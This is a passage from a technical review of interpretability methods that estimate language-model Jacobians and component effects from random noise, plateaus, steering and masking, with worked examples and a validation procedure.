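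The covariance-matched baseline also largely explains a result that had looked like a defect of sparse autoencoders: replacing a state with an autoencoder's reconstruction changes predictions far more than an isotropic displacement of the same length does. At layer 6, covariance-matched displacements of that length change predictions about as much as the reconstructions do, though the match varies between layers.

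For short displacements, the distance at the last layer grew in proportion to the displacement's length, as a non-zero Jacobian predicts. The average response therefore has a slope even near the natural state. But averages over 2 million tokens can hide the shapes of individual curves. In the individual curves that Lee and Heimersheim checked, natural and covariance-matched directions generally had more effect than isotropic ones, but the difference was less clear-cut than in the averages.

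### From lengths to noise scales

Isotropic noise of length ℓ has σ = ℓ/√d, and √768 is about 27.7. Two natural states at layer 6 are 81.59 apart on average, which gives this conversion:

| Length | Noise scale σ | Share of the average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 0.10 | 3% |
| 20 | 0.72 | 25% |
| 40 | 1.44 | 49% |
| 81.59 | 2.94 | 100% |
| 101 | 3.64 | 124% |

If the average distance is close to the root-mean-square distance, the coordinates of natural states have a standard deviation of roughly 81.59/√(2 × 768) ≈ 2.1. Noise with σ = 2.9 is therefore larger than the natural variation, and noise with σ = 0.1 is about a twentieth as large.

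Noise with σ = 2.94 is as long as the gap between two natural states, but its component along the line joining them has a standard deviation of only 2.94. Reaching the midpoint, 41 away, would take a draw 14 standard deviations out. If the output changes abruptly there, isotropic noise of this length will essentially never reveal the change by moving along the line.

### Plateaus in newer models

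In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They replaced the last token's state after the first layer with each of 50 evenly spaced mixtures of the states from two prompts. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the output typically stayed close to the first prompt's output, then jumped and stayed close to the second's. The jump was sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while in untrained models the output changed almost linearly. In the smallest Qwen2 model, the change was also nearly linear for similar prompts, such as two whose last words were "mist" and "dust".

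In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the jump through GPT-2 Large and found that each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them. Freezing the output of every attention block at its average over the mixtures made little difference, but freezing the feedforward blocks in the same way removed the plateaus. The Jacobians of the feedforward blocks were largest at the boundary, so an estimate made on a plateau poorly predicts how strongly the model responds at its edge.

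In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, extended the work to six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, including Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception without giving details. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the state at layer 2 and measured its displacement at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 prompts. They recorded the angle at which this response crossed a threshold, for pairs of perpendicular directions and for mixtures of each pair. If a displacement has components x and y along the two directions, each in units of what it takes to cross the threshold alone, their model puts the boundary at

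|x|ᵖ + |y|ᵖ = 1.

For a linear network, the squared response is the quadratic form δᵀJᵀJδ, so the boundary is an ellipse and p = 2. If the two responses overlap, this requires a suitable choice of axes. When p is above 2, a mixture of the two directions has to go farther than either pure direction to reach the boundary.

| Kind of direction in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between matched prompts, such as "he" and "she" | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
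| Active sparse-autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Optimised for a large response | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Difference between unmatched prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Main axes of natural variation | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The exponents for matched prompts stayed above 2 in all six models, at other layers, and with additive displacements instead of rotations. An exponent above 2 makes little difference for a pair of directions. If both are equally sensitive, a displacement split evenly between them has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as a displacement along one of them to have the same effect, which is 5% longer for an exponent of p = 2.3. The difference grows with the number of directions. If the rule held for 768 perpendicular directions of equal sensitivity, a displacement spread evenly over all of them would have to be about 54% longer.

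These exponents describe displacements large enough to leave the plateau. As a displacement shrinks, any smooth network with a non-zero Jacobian responds linearly, so random interventions with a very small σ cannot detect this preference for particular directions. A high exponent is also not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary tests, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with high p and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

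Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, followed states around whole circles in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Many of their tests used only a start-of-text token as context. The output's speed along such a circle is the length of a Jacobian-vector product. This speed was low around natural states and peaked about 90° away. On a circle through two natural states, a band of high speed separated them, whereas two artificial states with matching covariance usually shared one low-speed region.

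They call these regions basins, and steering can move a state from one to another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving the state at a single token into a "refusal" basin made the model refuse a harmless request. They also steered English text towards Chinese, setting the steering strength separately for each token so that the state landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. On web text, 78% of the predicted tokens were then Chinese, compared with 75% at the best fixed strength. The Jacobian at the starting state describes the basin the state is leaving, so it can't be expected to predict the outcome of such a move.

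### What normalisation layers do to the noise

Each block of a transformer normalises the residual stream before reading it. The version called RMSNorm divides a state by its root-mean-square entry, RMS(h) = ‖h‖/√d, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. LayerNorm also subtracts the average entry first. Leaving out the gains, the Jacobian of RMSNorm is

(1/RMS(h)) · (I − ĥĥᵀ),

where ĥ is h rescaled to length 1. Displacements perpendicular to h are divided by RMS(h), and those along h disappear. The ratio ρ = σ/RMS(h) therefore matters more than σ itself.

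Isotropic noise is nearly perpendicular to h in high dimensions, so it lengthens the state by a factor of about √(1 + ρ²). Normalisation then shrinks the original signal by the same factor, even though the noise barely touched it. For large d, the smoothed Jacobian of RMSNorm changes as follows, in units of 1/RMS(h):

| ρ | Response perpendicular to h | Response along h |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1 | 0 |
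| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

The response along h appears because lengthening h makes the noise a smaller share of the total. Antithetic pairs don't remove these changes, which are part of J_σ itself. Rotating the state instead of adding noise avoids them by keeping its length constant. The 40° plateau in GPT-2 corresponds to ρ = tan 40° ≈ 0.84, although Heimersheim and Mendel used covariance-matched directions.

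The blocks also add their outputs to the unnormalised stream. When the noise is much larger than the state, a block that normalises its contribution can add only a bounded amount to the stream, so the noise passes through nearly unchanged. Finlayson and colleagues chose circles over straight lines partly because states with very large norms behaved this way.

Some studies scale the noise to the size of the state. *Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026) tests a model that applies the same layers repeatedly. It sets σ = ρ·RMS(h) separately for each token, with ρ from 0.03 to 10, which turns the state by roughly 2° to 84°. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) also scales noise to the state and finds that state norms differ widely between model families. It attributes the fragility of the StarCoder and Pythia models to their larger states, which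 receive more noise in absolute terms. This can't be the whole explanation, because doubling both the state and the noise leaves the next block's normalised input unchanged. Larger noise could still matter if later blocks do not add proportionally larger outputs to the residual stream.

Normalisation could create plateau boundaries. The midpoint between two perpendicular states of equal length is 0.71 times as long as either, so normalisation magnifies disturbances there by a factor of 1.41. Shinkle and Heimersheim saw the state's length drop near the boundary, but a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm gave almost the same curves. That version began as an ordinary GPT-2, so it may have inherited plateaus that LayerNorm had helped to form.

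### How far a steering direction acts linearly

*A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive* (2026), a LessWrong post, proposes a way to calculate how far a state can move along a chosen direction before the response stops being linear. Let g, c and t be the first, second and third derivatives of the model's loss along the direction. For a push of strength α, the change in loss is

gα + ½cα² + (1/6)tα³ + ….

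The proposed radius is the strength at which the quadratic and cubic terms together reach a chosen fraction τ of the linear term, ignoring signs:

½|c|α² + (1/6)|t|α³ = τ|g|α.

Dividing by α and solving the quadratic equation gives

α* = 4τ|g| / (|c| + √(c² + (8/3)·τ|g||t|)).

For the function h³ at h = 1, the first three derivatives are 3, 6 and 6. With the post's default tolerance of τ = 0.5, the radius is 0.44. At that radius, the linear prediction is 1.31 and the true change is 1.96, which is 50% larger. When the quadratic and cubic terms have opposite signs, they partly cancel, and the radius is smaller than it needs to be.

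The post compares this radius with a directly measured one in eight models of 130 million to 3 billion parameters, two of them Mamba models, which are not transformers. It uses 120 inputs per model and seven methods of finding directions. The correlation between the two radii was between 0.49 and 0.80, depending on the model, over the cases where both could be resolved. In 43 combinations of model, layer and method, a push of strength 1 failed the linearity test on 52% to 100% of inputs, with a median of 92%. (A strength of 1 has no fixed length, because it depends on how long the steering vector is.)

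A correlation shows that the formula ranks directions and inputs usefully, but not that the predicted radius is the right size. The radius is a poor guide to how hard to push. In a test of making a model forget dangerous knowledge, the standard fixed strength worked, and it was 3 to 54 times the calculated radius. At every tolerance tried, the calculated radius removed less knowledge and did more damage to other abilities. In a test on personality traits, adapting the strength beat the strongest fixed push on 37 of 45 prompts according to one AI judge, but on 21 and 29 according to two others.

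The formula also relies on derivatives at a single point. For the rectified unit max(0, h) at h = 0.1, the second and third derivatives are zero, so the formula gives an infinite radius, even though a push of −0.2 turns the unit off. The plateau boundaries in trained models are smoother than this, but the formula would also miss a boundary outside the range where the cubic expansion is accurate.

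The relevant radius is different for a random intervention because antithetic pairs cancel the quadratic term. Only the cubic term limits the radius, which becomes α = √(6τ|g|/|t|). For h³ at h = 1 and τ = 0.5, this is 1.22 instead of 0.44. The calculation applies to one direction at a time, but noise perturbs all d directions at once, and the bias from curvature adds up over them. A more direct test is to estimate the matrix at σ and at 2σ and check whether the two estimates agree to within sampling error.

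### Do noisy states reveal the natural mechanism?

The main objection to isotropic noise is that it creates states the model would never produce and puts most of its squared length into directions in which natural states vary little. Suppose natural states have a standard deviation of 5 in each of 100 directions and 0.1 in each of the other 668. Isotropic noise then puts only about 13% of its squared length into the 100 directions that hold almost all the natural variation.

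Interventions other than random noise also produce unnatural states. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found such states with three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes of state, substituting sparse-autoencoder reconstructions, and swapping learned subspaces between inputs. They also proved that exchanging single coordinates between natural states eventually produces a state outside the natural set, unless that set is a box aligned with the axes. For example, if the natural set is the unit disc, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

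Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it lies in the behavioural null-space, the set of displacements v for which ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) at every state x considered. Here ψ is the part of the network the claim concerns. By this standard, noise in directions that don't affect the downstream network's output is harmless to an estimate of J, because the true effects in those directions are zero. In GPT-2, for example, every block subtracts the average entry, so adding the same number to all entries has no effect. A displacement that is harmless to a claim about the final output may still be harmful to a claim about an intermediate layer if later layers undo its effect.

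Pernicious departures activate hidden pathways, parts of the network that are silent on natural states. Their example has three rectified units whose outputs are added, with a positive total meaning class A:

- Unit 1: max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- Unit 2: max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- Unit 3: max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The natural class-A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activate units 1 and 2 respectively. The class-B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate no units. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B state changes the decision to A, but only by activating unit 3, which no natural state activates. The changed decision seems to confirm that the added vector carries the class, even though the network never normally reaches A this way.

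Such a departure can also affect the output only in some contexts. In an extended version, a separate context value, v₄, feeds a third class, C. With unit 3 active, the disturbed state gives A when v₄ is below 0.75 and C when it is above. No natural state gives C until v₄ passes 1.25, so a researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would miss the problem. Since nobody can test every context, Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far interventions depart from natural states and checking their effects in varied contexts. For random interventions, that means repeating the estimate on many prompts.

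### The reply that small noise stays close

One argument for random interventions is that a small σ keeps the disturbed states close to natural ones. In the small circuit, whether this works depends on how small σ is. At the first B state, unit 3 is 1 below its threshold and its weights have length 2. With σ = 0.1, turning it on takes a draw of at least five standard deviations, so it almost never turns on. With σ = 0.5, it turns on in 16% of runs, as often as unit 2.

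At the A states, however, unit 3's input is exactly zero, so half of all draws activate it no matter how small σ is. At (1, 0, 1, 0), the natural pathway's gradient is (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0.5), but as σ shrinks the estimate converges to (1.25, 0.75, −0.5, 0), because it also includes unit 3's weights multiplied by one half. The input is exactly zero because the example uses round numbers, but thresholds can also lie very close to natural states in real networks. The noise has to be small compared with the distance to the nearest relevant threshold, which the researcher usually doesn't know.

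How close a perturbed state is to natural ones also depends on how much states naturally vary in each direction. In the example with 100 wide directions and 668 narrow ones, noise with σ = 0.1 moves the state by 2.8, which is under 6% of its typical distance from the mean. But the noise doubles the variance in the 668 narrow directions. If each direction is measured in units of its natural standard deviation, the squared distance from the mean rises from about 768 to 1,436, which is 17 standard deviations above its natural average. A statistical test could therefore recognise the perturbed state as artificial every time. Whether this matters depends on how sharply F responds in the narrow directions.

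Plateaus support the reply in one respect, because a network that damps small disturbances should behave almost naturally when given a slightly unnatural state. Finlayson and colleagues found that artificial states inserted into Llama came to resemble natural ones over the following layers, at least in how fast their length grew.

The same damping limits what small noise can measure. On a plateau the Jacobian is correct but small, and it describes how the model behaves while nothing important changes. In the GPT-2 rotations, the output began to change appreciably at about ρ = 0.84, where the noise is nearly as large as the state. Noise at a tenth of that level largely avoids the objection about unnatural states but measures only the interior of the plateau. Noise strong enough to leave the plateau produces states that are far from natural. Targeted displacements between natural states are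 therefore better suited to studying what makes the model switch between behaviours, and random noise is best reserved for measuring the local response.

### Noise with the natural covariance

One compromise is to give the noise the shape of natural variation. If C = LLᵀ is the covariance matrix of natural states, the injected displacement is δ = sLε, where s sets its overall strength. In the example above, 99.7% of the displacement's squared length would then fall in the 100 wide directions.

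Like any anisotropic noise, this requires multiplying the cross-moment estimate by an inverse covariance. To derive the correction, note that the output F(h + sLε), as a function of ε, has the Jacobian J(h + δ)·sL. Stein's identity therefore gives, with J̄ for the average Jacobian over this noise,

E[Δεᵀ] = s·J̄L.

Multiplying both sides on the right by sLᵀ turns εᵀ into δᵀ:

E[Δδᵀ] = s²·J̄C, so J̄ = (1/s²) · E[Δδᵀ] · C⁻¹.

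Without the factor C⁻¹, the estimate mixes the network's sensitivity with the natural variance. Suppose J = (1, 1) and the two coordinates have natural standard deviations of 5 and 0.1. The uncorrected estimate converges to (25, 0.01), which makes the second coordinate look irrelevant even though both have the same effect per unit. Least squares on the actual displacements δ applies this correction automatically.

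The correction also magnifies sampling error in the narrow directions. In this linear example, the cross-moment estimator needs about 200 draws to get within 10% of the first coefficient and about 250,000 to do the same for the second. With isotropic noise, it needs about 300 for either. Covariance-matched noise is therefore a good choice only for directions in which natural states vary.

If C has no inverse, some directions receive no noise and their effects stay unknown, as in regression on natural activations. This always happens when a researcher estimates C from fewer states than there are dimensions. Adding isotropic noise with a small scale κ changes the covariance to s²C + κ²I, which has an inverse, but the small scale causes large errors in the directions that previously received no noise.

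Finlayson and colleagues could distinguish natural states even from artificial ones with the same mean and covariance, using how much a block lengthened each state. At the best layer, a natural state scored higher than an artificial one in 96.5% of random pairs in Qwen, 98.3% in Llama and 99.7% in OLMo. Lee and Heimersheim found that covariance-matched and natural differences had similar effects, which is compatible with this result because they compared directions in which to move a natural state, whereas Finlayson and colleagues replaced the state itself. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) report a similar split in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. States assembled from sparse-autoencoder features could imitate natural ones in a sensitivity test but had no comparable plateaus around them.

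### Isotropic in which coordinates?

Covariance-matched noise is isotropic if each direction is measured in units of its natural standard deviation. Changing coordinates from h to Th, where T is an invertible matrix, changes the Jacobian from J to JT⁻¹. Noise that is isotropic in the new coordinates, with variance σ² in each direction, has covariance σ²(TᵀT)⁻¹ in the old ones. It is isotropic in both only if T is a rotation, a reflection, a uniform rescaling or a combination of these.

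The learned gains of a normalisation layer make it matter in practice where isotropic noise is injected. Suppose two coordinates have gains of 0.1 and 10. If the noise is injected just before the gains, its standard deviation after them is 100 times larger in the second coordinate than in the first. If it is injected just after the gains, its standard deviation is the same in both. Both are reasonable places to intervene, and the network's structure provides no basis for choosing between them.

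If F is exactly linear, changing coordinates can change which direction has the strongest effect, but not the predicted effect of any given displacement. With J = (2, −1), the first coordinate has twice the effect of the second. If we rescale the first coordinate so that one old unit equals ten new ones, J becomes (0.2, −1), and the second coordinate has the larger effect. If F is curved, changing coordinates also changes the shape of the neighbourhood over which the noise averages the Jacobian, so the predicted effects can change too.

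J gives the effect per unit of the stored numbers, while JL gives the effect of a typical natural variation. In the earlier example with J = (1, 1), JL is (5, 0.1). Decomposing J and decomposing JL can rank directions in opposite orders, so a list of "most influential directions" is ambiguous unless the researcher states the units.

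## Recovering effect maps from forward passes alone

The choice of coordinates is less arbitrary when researchers perturb parts that the architecture already separates, such as attention heads. Most tests that recover many internal effects from joint perturbations use such parts. They switch off random groups of components, then use the results to estimate a separate effect for each component. Grouping saves computation. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that intervening on n components separately takes n forward passes, and measuring all their interactions takes 2ⁿ.

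### One equation for several methods

Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, treats patching, gradients and joint interventions as different ways of collecting measurements for a single equation:

ỹ = Ax + w.

Each row of A lists how strongly one intervention changes each component. The vector x contains the unknown effects, ỹ contains the measured changes in output per unit of intervention, and w contains the errors of the linear prediction. If the components were the entries of h and the rows were Gaussian vectors, solving this equation by least squares would give the estimator described earlier.

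Erramilli's probes are masks rather than Gaussian perturbations. Each mask selects some components from a list and leaves the others alone. Each selected component moves along a direction fixed in advance, usually by a large amount.

Erramilli measured the saving in interventions on a small transformer trained on symbols from two hidden random processes, not on GPT-2. Erramilli defined 32 components, one for each combination of layer and token position, and patched each one separately to get reference effects. Four components accounted for 98.4% of the total squared effect size. With 12 masks, orthogonal matching pursuit, a sparse-recovery method, estimated effects that had a 0.989 correlation with the reference and explained 93.5% of the variance in responses to new masks. Ridge regression, which doesn't assume sparsity, needed 32 masks for similar accuracy, the same number of interventions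 as patching every component separately.

Using masks therefore reduced the number of interventions from 32 to 12, in a case where four components accounted for almost all of the effect. Erramilli used a separate set of masks to decide how many components to keep, and the count of 12 does not appear to include those masks.

### Interactions in GPT-2

The GPT-2 experiment tested whether the separate effects of 13 attention heads add up. Earlier research had linked these heads to the IOI task. Three primary heads write the correct name, eight backup heads matter mainly when the primary ones are weakened, and two negative heads suppress names that other heads have copied. Erramilli measured 240 masks on 256 pairs of names, replacing each selected head's output with its average. The experiment did not assume sparsity, and it saved no interventions, since patching the heads one at a time would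 take only 13.

The output was the correct name's score minus the other name's score. The next table shows how well different models predicted this output for masks left out of the fit.

| Prediction model | Mean absolute error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Separate effect for each head | 0.379 | 75.9% |
| Separate effect for each group | 0.386 | 75.2% |
| Groups plus primary–backup interaction | 0.377 | 77.4% |
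| Groups plus primary–negative interaction | 0.259 | 88.7% |
| Groups plus backup–negative interaction | 0.386 | 75.4% |
| Groups plus all three interactions | 0.236 | 90.7% |

These errors apply to one prompt template and to a set of masks that Erramilli weighted towards removing at least two primary heads.

A related experiment that removed whole groups of heads under eight prompt conditions shows why one interaction matters so much. Removing the negative heads raised the correct name's lead by 2.27 when the primary heads were intact, but by only 0.44 when the primary heads were also removed, because there was much less copied evidence left to suppress. An additive model has to use the same estimate for both cases. If the masks removed the primary heads in half the runs, that estimate would be about 1.36, which is wrong for both.

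Small Gaussian noise would not blend the two cases like this, because it is centred on the natural state and pairwise interactions therefore average out of the estimated slopes. But those slopes also would not predict how the network behaves when a whole group is missing.

In another experiment, Erramilli added combinations of eight steering directions to the states of the language model Qwen-2.5-7B and measured the model's preference for refusing over complying. An additive map fitted at strengths 0.5 and 1 explained 98.3% of the variance on new combinations and prompts at strength 0.75, and adding all 28 pairwise products brought no detectable improvement. The experiment tested only interpolation between two known strengths, along eight directions out of thousands.

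### Searching a thousand heads

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) masked attention heads across whole models. In each evaluation, they set the outputs of a random subset of heads to zero (Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024) and measured the model's accuracy on a task, using 100 questions for mathematics and for code. They then estimated an effect for every head with Lasso, a regression that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and so favours sparse solutions. Their preferred design removes each head in about the same number of evaluations.

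The method assumes that only a few heads matter for a task and that their effects roughly add. For five important heads, the earlier expression s·log(d/s) is about 27. Bair and colleagues used 100 or 200 evaluations with this design. Removing each head separately takes 1,024 evaluations. A greedy search removes the head whose removal hurts performance most, then tests all the others again, and takes 5,120 evaluations to find five heads.

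The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell after removing the five heads each method selected. The masked results are averages over three random seeds.

| Task | Random masks | One head at a time | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.6 | 47.9 | 55.4 |
| Code | 11.7 | 17.0 | 20.0 |
| Swearing | 80.0 | 59.9 | 87.5 |
| Rhyming | 18.3 | 43.4 | 59.3 |

When Bair and colleagues compare methods, they report scores for the masks (48.4, 16.0, 85.4 and 34.5) that are all higher than the averages over seeds. On those averages, the masks do worse than testing heads one at a time on three of the four tasks, but they use far fewer evaluations.

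The masks also did not reliably recover the same heads. With 100 evaluations, they found on average a third of the five heads that mattered most for mathematics when removed one at a time, and with 300 they found 53%. Bair and colleagues point out that removing just two heads causes a 35% drop in mathematics performance, so the order of the rest matters less. The results are good evidence that masks can quickly find a few strong effects, but weak evidence about the accuracy of individual coefficients, because the main test removes the selected heads together.

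### Random noise around a task vector

The closest work to a direct test with random vectors concerns task vectors. A task vector is a vector that, when added to a model's internal state, makes the model perform a task without examples in the prompt. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained such vectors by gradient descent, then asked whether the layers after the point of addition act on a task vector θ as a linear map W, so that Wθ matches the change in the final layer's state.

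Injecting the same θ every time would reveal W's effect in only one direction, so Yang and colleagues injected θ + λᵢεᵢ, where εᵢ is random noise and λᵢ its scale. Because they scale each draw separately, the noise may not be exactly Gaussian. If the scaling gives every draw the same length, the difference from Gaussian noise is slight in a state with 4,096 entries, because the lengths of Gaussian vectors that size vary by about 1%.

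A more important difference is that the noise is centred on h + θ, while the change is measured from h. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with scale s and the fit is ordinary least squares without an intercept. Let b be the average change in output and J′ the smoothed Jacobian at h + θ, averaged over prompts. The fitted map then converges to

Wθ = (‖θ‖²·b + s²·J′θ) / (‖θ‖² + s²), and Wv = J′v for every v perpendicular to θ.

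When s is much smaller than the length of θ, the map gives the finite effect of the whole task vector along θ and the local slope at the displaced state in every other direction. It is therefore not the Jacobian at the natural state h, even with unlimited draws.

Yang and colleagues tested the map on a task in which the model labels film reviews "positive" or "negative". They calculated the direction that, according to W, most raises the two labels' combined score, rescaled it to the length of the task vector θ and injected it in place of θ. At most layers of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was similar to that with θ. W therefore contains at least one useful direction, but the test doesn't show that the rest of the matrix is right. For an ordinary Jacobian, one backward pass would give the same kind of direction.

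Yang and colleagues also split W into a rotation and a stretch, and report that early task vectors are rotated more than late ones. The rotation weights every singular direction equally, including weak ones, whose estimates are the least stable. An estimate of W could therefore predict the output accurately and still give an inaccurate rotation.

No published study appears to have estimated a language model's Jacobian from isotropic Gaussian noise around a natural state and checked the estimate against exact derivatives. The comparison by Rezvan and colleagues comes close, but it covers image-generation models and checks individual directions instead of a fitted matrix. Direct evidence for the whole procedure is therefore thin, although its mathematics is well established.

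### Sharing the noise when outputs are random

When outputs are random, using the same random numbers for both runs of a pair reduces the scatter, as in the earlier example of a model picking "yes". Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise, but common versions also add fresh random noise at every step, so two runs with the same settings produce different images even without an intervention.

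*Equal Path Cost, Unequal Output Effects* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a perturbed run with a reference run that has the same starting state and the same noise at every step, so the difference between the runs is the effect of the perturbation along that random path. To first order, a disturbance at one step reaches the output through the product of the Jacobians of all later steps, just as a change in h passes through later layers. The effects of disturbances at several steps add up and can cancel.

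Sharing sampling noise between the two runs of a pair can greatly reduce the number of pairs needed. For example, let Y = 0.5h + ξ, where ξ is standard normal sampling noise. Raising h by 0.1 raises the average output by 0.05. If the two runs use separate draws of ξ, measuring this effect to within 10% takes about 80,000 pairs. If they share ξ, it cancels, and one pair gives exactly 0.05.

The noise does not cancel completely when the state also affects its size. For example, if Y = 0.5h + (1 + 0.2h)ξ, raising h from 0 to 0.1 changes Y by 0.05 + 0.02ξ. About 16 pairs are then enough.

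Sharing sampling noise between the two runs does not bias the average difference, because each run on its own still has the correct distribution. But every new pair needs fresh noise, or the estimate describes only one random path. In text generation, if one run uses more random numbers than the other, the two can stop using the same number at the same token position. Assigning a random number to each position in advance prevents this.

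An intervention can still change the output distribution without changing its mean. If Y = (1 + h)ξ, the mean output is zero for every h, but a larger h spreads the outputs more widely. Guo and colleagues prove that the response of a feature's mean, relative to that feature's ordinary variation, gives only a lower limit on how much the output distribution changes, so a zero response is compatible with a large change. In this example, recording Y² as an additional output would reveal the change, because the mean of Y² has a slope of 2 at h = 0.

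### A complete procedure

A study that wants the whole matrix at one state could proceed as follows.

1. Specify the state, the outputs, the coordinates and the target, which may be J or J_σ. If the target is the effect of one known displacement, measure that displacement directly and stop.
2. Run the unperturbed network twice with the same random seed. Any difference is measurement noise, which division by a small σ would magnify.
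3. Choose a noise scale above the limit set by rounding, and plan to repeat the measurement at half and at double that scale.
4. Draw Gaussian directions, preferably several times as many as the state has entries. Run antithetic pairs, using the same sampling noise for both runs in a pair.
5. Set some draws aside for testing and divide the rest into two halves.
6. Fit the matrix by least squares to each half and to both together, using the displacements that remain after rounding.
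7. Apply the checks below, and report the results with σ and the units of the coordinates.

For a state with 768 entries, sampling 7,680 antithetic pairs at each of three noise scales takes 46,080 forward runs, while exact differentiation takes at most 768 forward-mode passes.

### What each check detects

| Check | Errors it detects | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out perturbations | Overfitting and nonlinear response at this σ | The gap between J_σ and J, and errors confined to a few directions |
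| Independent halves | Sampling error | Any error common to both halves, including rare events that neither sampled |
| Sweep over σ | Bias from curvature, and rounding | Even-order curvature, and thresholds out of reach at every scale |
| Exact Jacobian-vector products | Wrong size or sign, and distance from J | Jumps that derivatives ignore, and a wrong choice of layer in both methods |
| Layer with a known map | Coding errors, such as a factor of 2 or a transposed matrix | Nonlinearity in the layers under study |

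**Held-out perturbations.** With 768 entries, 1,536 draws and the earlier 5% residuals, least squares leaves about 2.4% of the variance unexplained on the draws used for the fit and about 9.5% on new draws. With exactly 768 draws, it would fit those draws perfectly even if the estimate were poor.

An estimate can predict well and still differ from the derivative. For F(h) = h³ at h = 0, the smoothed slope explains 60% of the variance at any σ, although the derivative is zero. Averaging over random directions also hides failures in individual directions. If all 768 directions matter equally and the estimate misses one completely, the unexplained share of the variance rises by only 0.13 percentage points. The test set should therefore include the displacements the researcher intends to predict.

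A test of the estimated map should also include one-sided changes. For F(h) = h + h² at h = 0 with σ = 1, a slope of 1 perfectly predicts the half-differences from antithetic pairs but leaves 75% of the mean square of the one-sided changes unexplained.

The halves have to be independent in everything random, so they need separate noise directions, separate sampling noise and, if the target is an average over prompts, separate prompts. If both halves use the same 20 prompts, you can't tell from their agreement how the map would change with 20 others.

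A sweep over σ is a more sensitive check when it reuses the same directions at every scale, because much of the sampling error is then the same in each estimate. For a smooth F and small σ, the bias grows as σ², so the change in the estimate from σ to 2σ should be about four times the change from σ/2 to σ. Erratic estimates at the smallest scale suggest rounding error.

Matching slopes at two noise scales are not enough to show that the estimate is independent of scale. For the hard step at h = −0.1, noise scales of 0.074 and 0.147 both give a slope of about 2.2, because the smoothed slope rises and then falls between them. At half the smaller scale, the slope drops to about 0.3.

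**Exact Jacobian-vector products.** Ĵ can be compared with the exact Jacobian J without computing all of J. The average squared length of Ĵv − Jv over 200 fresh Gaussian directions v measures the total squared error of Ĵ to within roughly 10%. If the error is much larger than expected from the disagreement between the halves, the likely cause is a coding error or a real gap between J_σ and J.

When software cannot compute derivatives, one can approximate them by taking small symmetric differences along a few chosen directions. *JaRS* (2026) does this in diffusion models, using two forward passes per channel of the image representation to obtain the row sums of a Jacobian.

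A mismatch with exact derivatives may also be informative about finite interventions. In Erramilli's small transformer, gradients explained only 81.8% of the variance in responses to large interventions, because saturation made the true effects smaller than predicted. Multiplying every predicted effect by one fitted number raised this to 96.0%, and eight forward measurements were enough to reach 94.8%. In the diffusion experiments, Guo and colleagues also found that first-order predictions could follow the pattern of responses across steps even where the predicted sizes were substantially wrong.

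The code can be tested on a layer whose map is already known. If noise is injected after a language model's final normalisation, the estimated map should match the rows of the unembedding matrix for the measured tokens. For GPT-2 small, least squares should recover these rows almost exactly with more than 768 draws, while the cross-moment estimate should still be off by about 32% after 7,680 draws. A cross-moment error far from 32% points to a mistake in the code. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* similarly checks its lens against the model's own readout. The cosine between them was at least 0.99999 in all 60 runs of the main protocol, and at least 0.9992 in other runs that used low-precision arithmetic.

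The unembedding is linear, so this test returns the same map at every σ. The researcher can check the effect of noise size by injecting the noise just before the final normalisation, which is nonlinear and also has a known Jacobian.

Compiled transformers allow a test over several layers. Erramilli used Tracr, which turns a short program into a working transformer, to build a network that detects the symbol A followed by B. An additive model was exact when the coordinates included the detector's output. It explained about half the variance when the coordinates contained only the previous and current symbols, and adding products of those coordinates made it exact again. A poor linear fit can therefore come from the choice of coordinates even when the code and sampling are sound.
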